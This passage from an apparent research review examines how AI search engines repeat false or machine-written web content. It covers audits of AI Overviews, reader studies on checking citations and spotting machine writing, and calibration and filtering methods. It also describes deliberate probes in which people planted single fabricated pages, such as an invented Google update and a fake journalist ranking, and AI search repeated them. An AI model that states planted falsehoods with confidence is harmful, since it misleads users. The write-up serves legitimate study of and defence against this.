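False pages also spread outside experiments. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, who works in search optimisation, describes asking Perplexity for recent news in her field. It reported a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" by Google and cited two pages. Ray knew that Google had released no such update. Both pages were agency blog posts that she judged to be AI-generated. She later found the same story on several other sites, and ChatGPT and two Google search products also presented the update to her as fact.

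Ray theorizes that a model invented the update in one article, and that automated sites then rewrote the article until the claim had enough citations to look established. If she is right, this is a real case of several pages descending from one draft. But she did not trace the first article or run a detector, so she inferred both the origin and the AI authorship.

Ray's own test suggests that a false claim may not need to appear on several sites for AI search to repeat it. In January 2026 she published a single AI-generated article on her blog about another fictitious update, with an absurd detail about leftover pizza. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated the claim within 24 hours, although hers was the only site that made it. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray also reports that a BBC journalist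 published a made-up ranking of journalists on a website with little traffic. Google's products and ChatGPT repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Google told the BBC that such questions fall into "data voids", where little reliable material exists, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them.

Futurism describes a similar case in medicine, in which Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity treated an invented disease called "bixonimania" as real. The fake papers about it contained references to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* that almost any human reader would have noticed.

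In all these cases, few or no accurate pages existed on the subject. They show that an engine can state a falsehood based on one or two pages, and they resemble the experiments by Liu, Wang and colleagues in which every passage supported a wrong answer. The cases are not a sample of ordinary searches, and people report failures more readily than successes.

### Accuracy and unwarranted certainty

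Tests on broader sets of questions have found much milder problems. AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time, according to New York Times figures cited by Search Engine Journal. But the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the accurate answers, up from 37% with an earlier Gemini model. So only about 40% of all answers were both accurate and fully supported by their links.

Ray calculates from the error rate that AI Overviews produce tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation assumes that an overview appears on every one of Google's roughly five trillion searches a year. In an audit described by the news site of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU, 2026), overviews appeared for only 13.7% of searches. At that rate, there would still be about 7 million wrong answers an hour. This figure is rough because the audit used trending topics rather than a random sample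 of searches.

Jacob Montgomery, Umar Iqbal and Haofei Xu ran the audit between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They made 55,393 searches, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 verifiable claims and compared each claim with the pages the overview cited. About 11% of the claims had no support in those pages or contradicted them.

The 11% looks hard to reconcile with the 56%, but the units differ. The audit counted single claims, and its overviews contained about 13 each. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, the share of overviews with at least one unsupported claim among *n* would be

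$$1 - 0.89^{\,n}$$

If unsupported claims occurred independently, the chance that an overview contained at least one would be 56% for seven claims and 78% for 13. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain overviews, which would lower these figures, but a small error rate per claim can still mean a large one per answer.

Poor sources do not seem to be the main cause of these errors. Montgomery and colleagues found that the domains cited in AI Overviews had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary first-page results for the same searches, and that the overviews relied less on user-generated content. Many of the errors must therefore have arisen when the model summarised its sources, so removing synthetic pages would not correct them.

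*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes an earlier test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite it among the evidence that such engines often fail to decline questions they cannot answer accurately. The engines have changed a great deal since, and the test concerned news citations, so the later figures for AI Overviews do not measure progress on the same task.

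The evidence on tone is weaker than the evidence on accuracy. Ray reports that readers commenting on the New York Times article complained that AI Overviews never express uncertainty and sound the same whether they are right or wrong. If that is true, an engine that is right 91% of the time is overconfident by only 9 points on average, but its tone doesn't help readers identify the wrong answers. It would use the same tone to answer a question about an invented update, when its answer is almost certain to be false. ChatGPT's remark about Google's official announcements shows that engines sometimes express doubt, but no audit here measured how often.

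### From citation counts to calibration

The prevalence audits did not test whether the flagged pages were false. Some of the pages Pangram flagged were PubMed Central papers whose authors may have used a model only to improve their English. Without accuracy rates for flagged and unflagged pages, nobody can fill in *a_h* and *a_s*, the rates at which answers from human and synthetic sources are right.

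The formula for a changing mix gives an estimate of the possible effect on calibration. Suppose a system was well calibrated when all its answers rested on human sources, and answers from synthetic sources are right 20 percentage points less often. The system would be overconfident by about 3 points with a synthetic share of 16%, and by about 9 points with a share of 43%.

Even this calculation equates the share of pages with the share of answers. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, answers with citations cited nine pages on average. If 16% of pages are AI-written and these are spread at random, 79% of such answers cite at least one. If the AI-written pages are concentrated in certain answers, the share could be far lower. Neither figure measures how many answers depended on an AI-written page, since the pages an engine cites are not exactly the ones it relies on.

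Outside researchers cannot test whether a page changed an answer, because the public versions of these products do not let them remove the page and run the question again. The products also don't normally display a probability with each answer, so an outside audit can score the confidence expressed in the wording but cannot calculate the ECE of the system's internal confidence. Researchers could approximate both tests by giving the cited pages to a similar model through a developer interface, with and without the flagged ones, and asking for its confidence each time. The companies could run both tests on the product itself, since they have the search records and can read the token probabilities.

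## Experiments on readers: whether they can tell and whether they check

Publishers almost never disclose that a model wrote a page, so readers of an AI search answer must usually work out for themselves whether its sources are machine-written. That means opening the sources, recognising machine writing in them, and noticing when several pages come from one original. Readers who fail at any of these steps can judge the answer only by its wording and links.

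### How many sources people open

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Search Engines in the AI Era*, watched 21 people, mostly doctoral students, researchers and industry specialists, use both AI search and Google. In 90-minute video sessions, the participants asked technical questions from their own fields and questions on public debates, and thought aloud as they read the results. Each used one of three AI systems. The table shows averages per question:

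| System | Sources displayed | Sources cited | Sources hovered over | Sources opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.00 | 2.58 | 2.12 | 1.29 |
| Bing Copilot | 4.46 | 2.80 | 2.10 | 0.76 |
| YouChat | 3.57 | 3.57 | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| Google | not reported | not applicable | 11.81 | 3.80 |

With AI search, participants opened about one source per question and left roughly three-quarters of the displayed sources unopened. Some of the difference from Google is expected, since readers given a list of links usually have to open something. But the researchers had encouraged participants to follow links, so people searching on their own might open fewer.

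Participants also checked fewer sources when a debate question leaned towards their own view, opening an average of 0.48, compared with 1.72 when it leaned the other way. (These figures come from the paper's table, because its text swaps the numbers for hovering over sources and opening them.) The AI systems often took whichever side the question implied, so readers who asked a leading question tended to get an answer they agreed with and leave its sources unread.

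Larger experiments found even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions. The answers came from ChatGPT, were cut to three sentences, and had zero, one or five numbered citations. Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. About 42% of those who saw citations hovered over at least one. The paper counts hovering as checking, but hovering revealed only the web address, so these participants may not have read the page.

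Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews. Participants who saw the answers with links made 0.33 more clicks per answer than those who saw the same text without links. The count includes all clicks on the page, even those on the rating questions. If all the extra clicks went to links, participants opened about one link for every three answers.

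None of these figures comes from ordinary use. People may check more carefully than a paid participant when they are worried about a symptom, or not check at all when they are settling a bet.

### Whether untrained readers recognise machine writing

Clark and colleagues found in 2021 that untrained readers identified text by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, no better than chance. Training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) describes this result and another by Dugan and colleagues, whose texts switched from human to machine writing partway through. Participants found the exact switch in 23.4% of cases, but picked out a machine-written sentence in 72.3%. The second figure is more relevant to mixed webpages, where a reader only needs to notice that a model wrote part of the text.

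*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) lists similar results from other kinds of writing. In six experiments, 4,600 participants were 50% to 52% accurate at telling whether a person or a model had written a self-description. On poems, accuracy was 46.6%, and readers rated the machine-written ones higher for rhythm and beauty. Accuracy below 50% suggests that some of the cues readers use mislead them. For example, *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that people tend to take personal pronouns as a sign of a human author.

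More recent experiments have had similar results. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) asked people to judge whether news texts came from a person or a model. Their average ratings of the two kinds of text differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They rated text from open models with as few as 7 billion parameters no differently from GPT-4o's. They became more accurate over the first 15 to 20 judgments, but after about 30 they grew less accurate and increasingly called everything fake.

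The size of that experiment is unclear. The paper reports 2,318 judgments by 1,054 participants, but it also reports that each participant judged at least five texts, which would give at least 5,270 judgments.

Professional knowledge of the subject does not seem to help much either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a 2025 study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human-written ones. In another study, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice on mental health from that of experts. Eight spine surgeons and trainees did no better with applicants' personal statements, though a study that small could fail to detect a moderate ability.

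### Readers who often use language models

People who write with language models can be far better than others at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to judge whether articles were machine-written, in batches of 60. Half of each batch came from publications such as the Associated Press and the New York Times. A model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

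GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four people who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of them but also flagged about 52% of the human articles. Five people who often used the models for writing or editing caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged 3% of the human ones. The researchers gave neither group any training or feedback.

The false alarms matter as much as the catches. If a reader flags a share *h* of AI pages and a share *f* of human pages, a flag changes the odds that a page is AI-written as follows:

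$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

Suppose that 16% of the cited pages are AI-written, the share that Allaham and Diakopoulos's detector flagged in their audit. The last column shows the chance that a page is AI-written once a reader has flagged it:

| Readers | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | *h*/*f* | Chance that a flagged page is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
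| Four people who did not write with models | 57% | 52% | 1.1 | 17% |
| 63 lecturers | 57% | 36% | 1.6 | 23% |
| Five frequent users | 93% | 3% | 28 | 84% |

An inexperienced reader's suspicion is therefore almost useless as evidence, since it raises the chance that a page is machine-written only from 16% to 17%. This calculation assumes that readers do as well on webpages as on the test articles. They may do worse, because the human-written articles in Russell and colleagues' test were professionally edited journalism. A formulaic product page written by a person might look machine-written even to a frequent user of language models.

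The inexperienced readers did not seem to know how badly they were doing. They rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.39 for the frequent users. In their explanations, the inexperienced readers took rare words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine and correct grammar as a sign of a person. The frequent users looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

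Across all five batches, a majority vote of the frequent users misclassified only one of 300 articles. But a person reading an AI search answer judges alone, and individual results were less stable. The average share that individuals caught fell to 79% on articles by o1-pro, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024, and to 74% when the researchers told the model to make its writing seem more human. Most of this decline came from one annotator, who had caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but caught only 17% of o1-pro's and none of the humanised ones because they relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

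Five people are enough to show that the skill exists, but not how common it is among frequent users, especially because the researchers looked for people like the best performer in their first trial. o1-pro is now an old model, so the figures may not hold for current ones, although readers have also had more practice since then.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* looks outside experiments, at Amazon reviews in which readers accuse books of being machine-written. It notes that the accusations could reflect real recognition, mistakes or both.

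### Whether readers notice a shared origin

A reader has to look at two or more pages to notice that they repeat each other. In the sessions run by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, participants opened a median of 1 source per question for Perplexity and Bing Copilot and 0.5 for YouChat, so on at least half of the questions they opened no more than one page.

Even so, 12 of the 21 participants complained that separately numbered citations led to the same or very similar content. In one case, Perplexity retrieved eight sources, many of them duplicates, and cited them as if they were different. One participant who found such a case said they should have checked the citations on an earlier answer too.

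The figure of 12 out of 21 is not a detection rate, because nobody counted how many participants were shown duplicates. The participants were also specialists reading aloud for a researcher, and the duplicates they described were nearly identical pages or one site cited several times. A model's rewrites of one page would be harder to spot.

Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but did not trust answers with five citations significantly more than answers with one. This is indirect evidence that readers do not count sources, because five citations should have raised trust further if readers had treated each one as a separate confirmation.

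Readers may give five links the same weight as one because a single citation is enough to reassure them, as Ding and colleagues suggest, and not because they allow for copying. Equal weight is right if the five sources are copies, but much too cautious if they are independent.

Repetition could still mislead such a reader through the wording of the answer. If five copies of a report lead a model to write "studies agree" instead of "one report suggests", the reader may become more confident without counting the links. None of these experiments varied whether the sources were independent, so they do not show whether people would discount copies they recognised.

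### What links do to trust

Li and Aral ran their preregistered experiment in March and April 2024, with a sample designed to be representative of US adults. All participants saw the same nine answers, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each one was. Li and Aral measured trust as the average of these five ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

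Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points, a statistically significant but small effect of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and among those who did not work in technology.

Li and Aral also replaced one link per answer with a broken address or an irrelevant page, leaving the others valid. This lowered trust by only 0.02 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though the margin of error also allows for a loss of about 0.05 points, half the benefit of having links at all. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken", but their results better support the narrower claim that readers seldom react to one bad link among several good ones. Participants opened so few links that most would have had no chance to find the bad one.

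Ding and colleagues showed some groups only random citations, taken from the questions of earlier participants. Trust was significantly lower with random citations than with valid ones. This need not conflict with Li and Aral's result, because readers could hover over a citation and see that its web address was unrelated to the question, and every citation in the answer had the same fault.

Ding and colleagues write that even random citations raised trust above the level for answers without any, but the one direct comparison in their main text does not support this. When participants hovered over random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. Their test of the number of citations also treated each person's ten ratings as independent. Someone who rates one answer generously will probably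 rate the next one generously too, so the results are less certain than they appear.

People who checked citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed problems, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because participants chose when to check.

All 21 specialists in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' sessions complained of citations that did not support the statements they were attached to, but one admitted to usually checking only that a link was there: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." Sixteen also objected to the confident tone of the answers, including on matters of opinion.

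### What displayed confidence does to trust

Marking the uncertain parts of an answer is one way to help readers. Li and Aral tested this with coloured highlighting, which lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, more than links raised it. They write that showing the system's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low.

Their data do not support the claim about high confidence. Some highlighted answers had both green marks, for high certainty, and orange marks, for low certainty, and the rest had only orange. None had only green, so the experiment never tested a display of high confidence alone.

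The effect of the mixed display can be estimated from the other results. The same participants trusted answers 0.338 points less when the marks were all orange than when they were mixed. If the two versions were about equally common and *m* is the effect of mixed marks compared with none, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(m - 0.338) = -0.157$$

which gives *m* = 0.012, or practically zero. On this estimate, nearly all of the loss came from the answers with only orange marks. Readers may thus have responded sensibly, by trusting an answer less when every mark on it signalled doubt. Whether they adjusted by the right amount is unknown, because the experiment did not compare trust with the accuracy of the marked statements.

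Li and Aral marked statements by hand instead of using a model's stated confidence. They used green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that other webpages contradicted. Participants read that green meant Google had found similar content online. This kind of signal could do harm when sources are synthetic, because five copies of one false page would count as similar content and turn the claim green.

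Participants also spent about five seconds less on each answer when it had highlighting. They may have relied on the colours instead of reading closely, which would make misleading colours more harmful.

### What an AI label does to trust

Li and Aral presented the same text to some participants as an ordinary Google result and told them that AI had not written it. These participants' trust was 0.04 points higher than when the text carried an AI label. The difference was significant in a standard test, but a test that randomly reshuffled the group assignments to see how often chance would produce such a gap gave a *p*-value of 0.27. The evidence that the label lowered trust is therefore weak. The label had a clearer effect on willingness to share the answer with a friend, which was 0.14 points higher without it.

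This label described the answer, not its sources. A note beside each link saying that a model wrote the page might have a different effect, because it would help readers tell the sources apart. It could also lead them to distrust accurate pages that a model wrote. Such a note would have to come from publishers or detectors, and neither is reliable for individual pages.

### Whether search results expose a false answer

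Readers may not need to recognise machine writing if they can find out that an answer is false. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested this with 560 US participants. Each rated nine answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1, of which three were true, three subtly false and three clearly false. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to search Google themselves. The table shows how accurate participants thought the answers were, from 1 to 5:

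| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Clearly false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers by about 0.2 to 0.4 points. But participants' average rating of the subtly false answers was still above the midpoint, on the wrong side of the scale.

Participants rated true answers higher only when they searched for themselves. The supplied results were about as relevant and as often correct as the ones participants found, so quality does not explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system offers evidence for its own answer.

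People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings of true answers than people who saw no search results (4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.91), but not significantly more confident in their ratings of false ones. Searching therefore raised confidence mainly when the answer was true, as good calibration requires.

These benefits depended on good sources. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, and Nahar and colleagues did not test poor search results. They cite a 2024 study by Aslett and colleagues, which found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it.

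Unlike AI search systems, the models in the experiment answered without retrieving anything, so the Google results were a separate check. A reader who looks up the same question after an AI search may find many of the pages the answer came from, and their agreement with it adds no evidence. For an invented Google update or a fictitious disease, a second search could return only the pages behind the false answer.

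Developers may have little commercial reason to encourage checking. Participants who saw search results rated the models lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 among those who did not. But six of the nine answers were false, and the ratings of a more accurate system might fall less.

### From one text to a whole evidence base

None of these experiments asked people to judge whether the sources behind an answer were, as a group, machine-written. The results on recognising single texts are only a proxy for that ability and could understate or overstate it.

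They could be too pessimistic because several pages offer more clues than one. Suppose a reader opens five pages that are either all human-written or all machine-written, judges each one, and goes with the majority. If the reader matched the lecturers' average accuracy of 60.5% on single texts and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 69% of the time. By comparing the pages, a reader could also notice that they make the same points in the same order or share an odd example.

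The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. The annotator who missed all 30 humanised articles would have gained nothing from reading five of them. Real evidence bases also mix human-written and machine-written pages, so a majority vote may have no single right answer.

Results on single texts overstate how well readers can detect machine-written sources when they don't open those sources. The system rewrites all its sources in its own style, so the answer reads like machine writing whether people or models wrote them. Even readers as skilled as Russell and colleagues' best annotators could tell from the prose only that a model wrote the answer, which they already knew.

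A direct test could adapt the experiment proposed earlier for models, with fictional events and five sources per answer. Participants would estimate how many of the sources were machine-written, how many separate reports the sources were based on, and how likely the answer was to be right. If participants knew how reliable each report was, researchers could compare their confidence in the answer with the confidence that the evidence justified. Some participants would have to read every page, while others could open as many as they liked. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the failure comes from not reading the sources and how much from not recognising that they are machine-written or repeat the same report.

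## Tested ways to keep confidence in line with the evidence

Because readers open few of the sources behind an answer, keeping confidence in line with the evidence depends mostly on the system. Developers can train it to judge its answers better, or they can control which pages reach the model and how much weight each one gets. With few exceptions, such as the method in *NOVA*, researchers have measured calibration for the training methods only on ordinary, mostly human-written documents. They have tested some of the methods for selecting or weighting pages on copied or machine-written text, but without measuring calibration.

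### CalibRAG: forecasting whether a document will help

Jang and colleagues designed CalibRAG for users who make decisions after reading a model's answer. Its main component is a forecasting function, a model that takes a query and one document and estimates the probability that an answer based on that document will lead the user to the right decision.

To train it, they took questions from three public sets, had GPT-4o-mini turn each one into a query, and retrieved 20 documents per query. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a text from each document. A model standing in for the user then answered the question from that text ten times. The share of right answers, *b*, became the target for the forecast *f*:

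$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,b_i \log f_i + (1-b_i)\log(1-f_i)\,\big]$$

If a document led to seven right answers out of ten, this loss is lowest when *f* is 0.7, so the function learns to output probabilities and not just a ranking.

For a new question, the system retrieves 20 documents, makes a forecast for each, writes its answer from the document with the highest forecast, and reports that forecast as its confidence. If no forecast reaches 50%, it can rewrite the query and search again.

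The baselines were language models fine-tuned to state or predict their confidence, using only the top-ranked document. The table compares CalibRAG with whichever of the four had the lowest ECE:

| Question set | Retriever | Baseline: ECE / accuracy | CalibRAG: ECE / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 0.192 / 34.4% | 0.060 / 42.7% |
| Natural Questions | Contriever | 0.183 / 36.0% | 0.031 / 46.6% |
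| WebQA | BM25 | 0.193 / 36.0% | 0.057 / 43.8% |
| WebQA | Contriever | 0.175 / 35.6% | 0.097 / 44.2% |
| BioASQ (medical, yes-or-no) | MedCPT | 0.319 / 57.8% | 0.241 / 70.8% |
| MMLU-Med | MedCPT | 0.326 / 55.4% | 0.063 / 57.2% |
| PubMedQA | MedCPT | 0.387 / 43.6% | 0.225 / 62.2% |

Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from the forecasts rather than from document selection. On WebQA with BM25, CalibRAG had an ECE of 0.078 even when it had to use the top-ranked document. When Jang and colleagues instead chose documents by a baseline's stated confidence, accuracy rose to 42.4% but the ECE was 0.208. Natural Questions and WebQA have exactly the same AUROC and Brier score in the published BM25 results, which may be a copying error.

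The training questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD and WikiQA, which predate ChatGPT and draw on Wikipedia and other webpages. Jang and colleagues call their training data synthetic, but only the queries and labels are, not the documents. In such a corpus, a page that answers the question directly is usually right. The function may therefore have learned to give direct answers a high forecast, which would be a mistake when a false page has been written to answer the question. Calibration was already much worse on two of the three medical sets, even though their documents were also ordinary.

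CalibRAG has some protection against repetition because its confidence depends on a single document, so five copies of a page don't raise it. But for the same reason, it cannot become more confident when five independent pages agree, or less confident when the other 19 documents contradict the one it chose. Many versions of a false page would also give it more chances to overrate one, since it always picks the document with the highest forecast.

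### A confidence predictor in two stages

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, check the retrieved text first and the answer second. The first stage uses conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from examples with known answers. The researchers collected questions whose source document they knew, looked at the retrieval scores of the correct chunks (pieces of documents), and set the threshold so that 90% of them passed. For new questions, the system discards every chunk below the threshold. If the new data resemble the old, this guarantees that

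$$P(\text{chunk passes} \mid \text{chunk is correct}) \ge 0.9$$

Geissler and colleagues' formula reverses the guarantee, giving the probability that a passing chunk is correct. The method cannot guarantee this, because the threshold depends only on the scores of correct chunks. Suppose one of ten chunks is correct and has a 90% chance of passing, and half of the other nine also pass. On average, 0.9 correct chunks and 4.5 wrong ones pass, so only about 17% of passing chunks are correct. Synthetic pages that rank as well as correct ones would pass just as easily.

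The second stage examines attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. It calculates how much each part of the model attended to each chunk, compared with the whole context and the answer so far. A logistic regression, trained with GPT-3.5's judgments as labels, then uses these ratios to predict whether the answer is consistent with the context.

Geissler and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions and 12 sets from RAGBench. The filter raised the share of consistent answers on nine of the 13 sets, by up to 6.5 points, and lowered it on four. The largest loss was 15.6 points, on a set of financial questions for which the retriever often failed to find the right chunk. Across all 13 sets, the share fell by an average of 0.4 points. The second stage reached an AUROC of up to 0.77 on the kinds of data it had trained on and did worse on others. They did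 not report an ECE, so their results don't show whether 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are consistent.

A synthetic corpus would expose a more basic problem. The method can catch an answer that departs from its sources, but even a perfect second stage would give high confidence to an answer that faithfully repeats a false page, because that answer is consistent with its context.

### CalibraRL: putting calibration into the reward

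Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, train the answering model itself by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model reads five passages and writes 32 responses, each either an answer or "I don't know". An answer earns

$$r = 2y - 1 - 0.5\,(c - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c* is its average token probability. A wrong answer earns −1.41 at a confidence of 0.9 but −1.05 at 0.3, so confident mistakes cost more.

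The reward for "I don't know" depends on how many of the model's other responses to the question were right and how many were wrong. If two were right and eight wrong, there is an estimated 97% probability that the model answers this question correctly less than half the time, and "I don't know" receives a reward of +0.47. If eight were right and two wrong, that answer receives −0.47. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

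The table shows results before and after training. The last three columns follow from the published scores and give shares of all questions:

| Model | Question set | ECE | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.318 → 0.193 | 27% → 27% | 37% → 12% | 36% → 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.147 → 0.133 | 51% → 61% | 24% → 15% | 25% → 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 0.433 → 0.348 | 20% → 21% | 32% → 16% | 48% → 64% |
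| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 0.444 → 0.266 | 34% → 31% | 46% → 24% | 20% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.239 → 0.172 | 58% → 63% | 26% → 15% | 17% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.513 → 0.338 | 26% → 26% | 35% → 19% | 40% → 55% |

The average expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 31%, and the share of wrong answers roughly halved. Outside TriviaQA, the models gave about as many right answers as before and declined to answer many more questions. The ECE covers only the questions the models answered, so part of its fall must come from leaving out questions they would have got wrong. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence in the remaining answers rose in four of the six cases.

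The strongest baseline, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. CalibraRL's answers were right more often than TruthRL's, by an average of 4 points for Llama and 5 for Qwen. But Zhang and colleagues report no ECE for TruthRL or for their own method without the confidence penalty. The test therefore does not show that the penalty improved calibration, since learning to decline alone might have improved it.

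All the passages came from Wikipedia, so the method is also untested on synthetic sources. Developers could retrain a model on a corpus that includes such sources, because the training needs only questions with known answers, but they might have to repeat this as the corpus changed. Even among the existing question sets, a Llama model trained on TriviaQA gave more wrong answers than right ones on HotpotQA.

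### Filtering out synthetic pages

The most direct way to deal with synthetic sources is to remove them before the model reads them. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends that RAG systems detect and exclude AI-generated content. Druck and Smith suggest such a filter against the collapse they simulated, but doubt it would be reliable, because rewording and unfamiliar models can fool detectors. There may be no published experiment that measures how a detector inside a RAG system affects accuracy or calibration.

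Some consequences follow from the detectors' error rates. Suppose a search finds ten relevant pages, five of them synthetic, and the detector misses 31% of synthetic pages, as Pangram did on the presumed AI articles in Allaham and Diakopoulos's check. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one synthetic page gets through is

$$1 - 0.69^5 \approx 0.84$$

On average, 1.55 of the five synthetic pages remain, so if the filter keeps all the human pages, the synthetic share falls from 50% to about 24%. This could still be worthwhile for a system calibrated on human sources. If answers from synthetic sources are right 20 percentage points less often than answers from human sources, and the system uses the two kinds of page in proportion to their numbers, its overconfidence would fall from 10 points to about 5.

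The detector's misses may not be independent, especially if one model wrote all five pages in the same style. In the extreme case, the detector catches all five pages 69% of the time and none the other 31%. The average number of pages that remain is the same as with independent misses, but when the filter fails, all five repetitions reach the retrieval-augmented model.

A filter can also remove human-written pages. This appears to be rare for the best detectors in English, but *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh. The detector also tended to give human text higher AI scores than machine text, so filtering with it could raise the share of machine-written text. A simple classifier the researchers trained on Kazakh caught 78.8% of machine text from familiar models and flagged 2.2% of human text. Developers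 would therefore have to test a filter in every language the system covers.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes repeated text, whether a person or a machine wrote it. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) traces exact duplicates to passages that appear in several documents and to documents indexed more than once. Systems that combine keyword and dense search can also retrieve the same document twice. Exact duplicates are easy to remove because every character matches.

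Edited copies require a measure of similarity. The detector that Metales and colleagues built splits each article into overlapping runs of five words and estimates how many of these runs two articles share:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The detector links articles from different outlets when *J* is at least about 0.6. Lightly edited reprints had a median *J* of 0.81, but rewrites by language models had only 0.04 to 0.06, so the detector found none of them.

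A lower threshold would link more rewrites, but it would also link unrelated pages. *Cross-Attention Calibrated Deduplication for Retrieval-Augmented Generation System* (2026) describes this trade-off as the central problem of deduplication, since a system must recognise true duplicates without discarding texts that only cover the same topic.

Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on names. When two reports look alike, it calculates the share of people, places and organisations named in the later one but not the earlier one. A rewrite adds few new names, whereas a reporter who gathers information independently usually adds several. The test separated model rewrites from 100 independent reports almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But it recognised only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with another article.

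### Grouping pages by origin

Once a system has linked the pages that share an origin, it can count each group once. Metales and colleagues tested this with 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted claims. A model judged whether each claim was true, either from all the reports or from one report per group. With all the reports, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 56% to 62%. With one report per group, the rates were:

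| How the false claim spread | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 9% | 7% |
| Rewrites by a model | 14% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 34% | 25% |

The drawback was that phi4 accepted 2.4 points fewer true claims and Llama 10 points fewer. The test is the best evidence that grouping works on machine-written text, but the models were deciding what a system should learn from a stream of news, not answering a user's questions. They also gave verdicts without probabilities, so the test did not measure calibration.

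Grouping cannot help much if a model accepts any claim it finds on a single page. In a separate test with invented people, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of false claims after one report and 100% after three copies. Grouping also fails when several sites coordinate on a false claim without copying each other's text, a problem that Metales and colleagues leave open.

Filtering out machine-written pages discards accurate pages along with false ones. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, the optimised synthetic pages were correct more often than the original webpages, so a filter that caught every synthetic page would have removed the more accurate sources. Grouping keeps such pages but limits how often they count.

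Take the earlier case in which five pages support a claim, two independent pages contradict it, and each independent source is right 70% of the time. If the five pages are synthetic and come from one draft, the systems would reach these levels of confidence:

| Method | Sources for and against | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Count every page | 5 to 2 | 93% |
| Filter that misses two of the five | 2 to 2 | 50% |
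| Perfect filter | 0 to 2 | 16% |
| Perfect grouping | 1 to 2 | 30% |

The two pages left after perfect filtering justify 16% confidence, but the filter discards evidence from a draft that is right 70% of the time. Grouping uses all the evidence and gives 30%. If the synthetic pages rest on separate reports, the filter discards even more evidence, while correct grouping would count each report.

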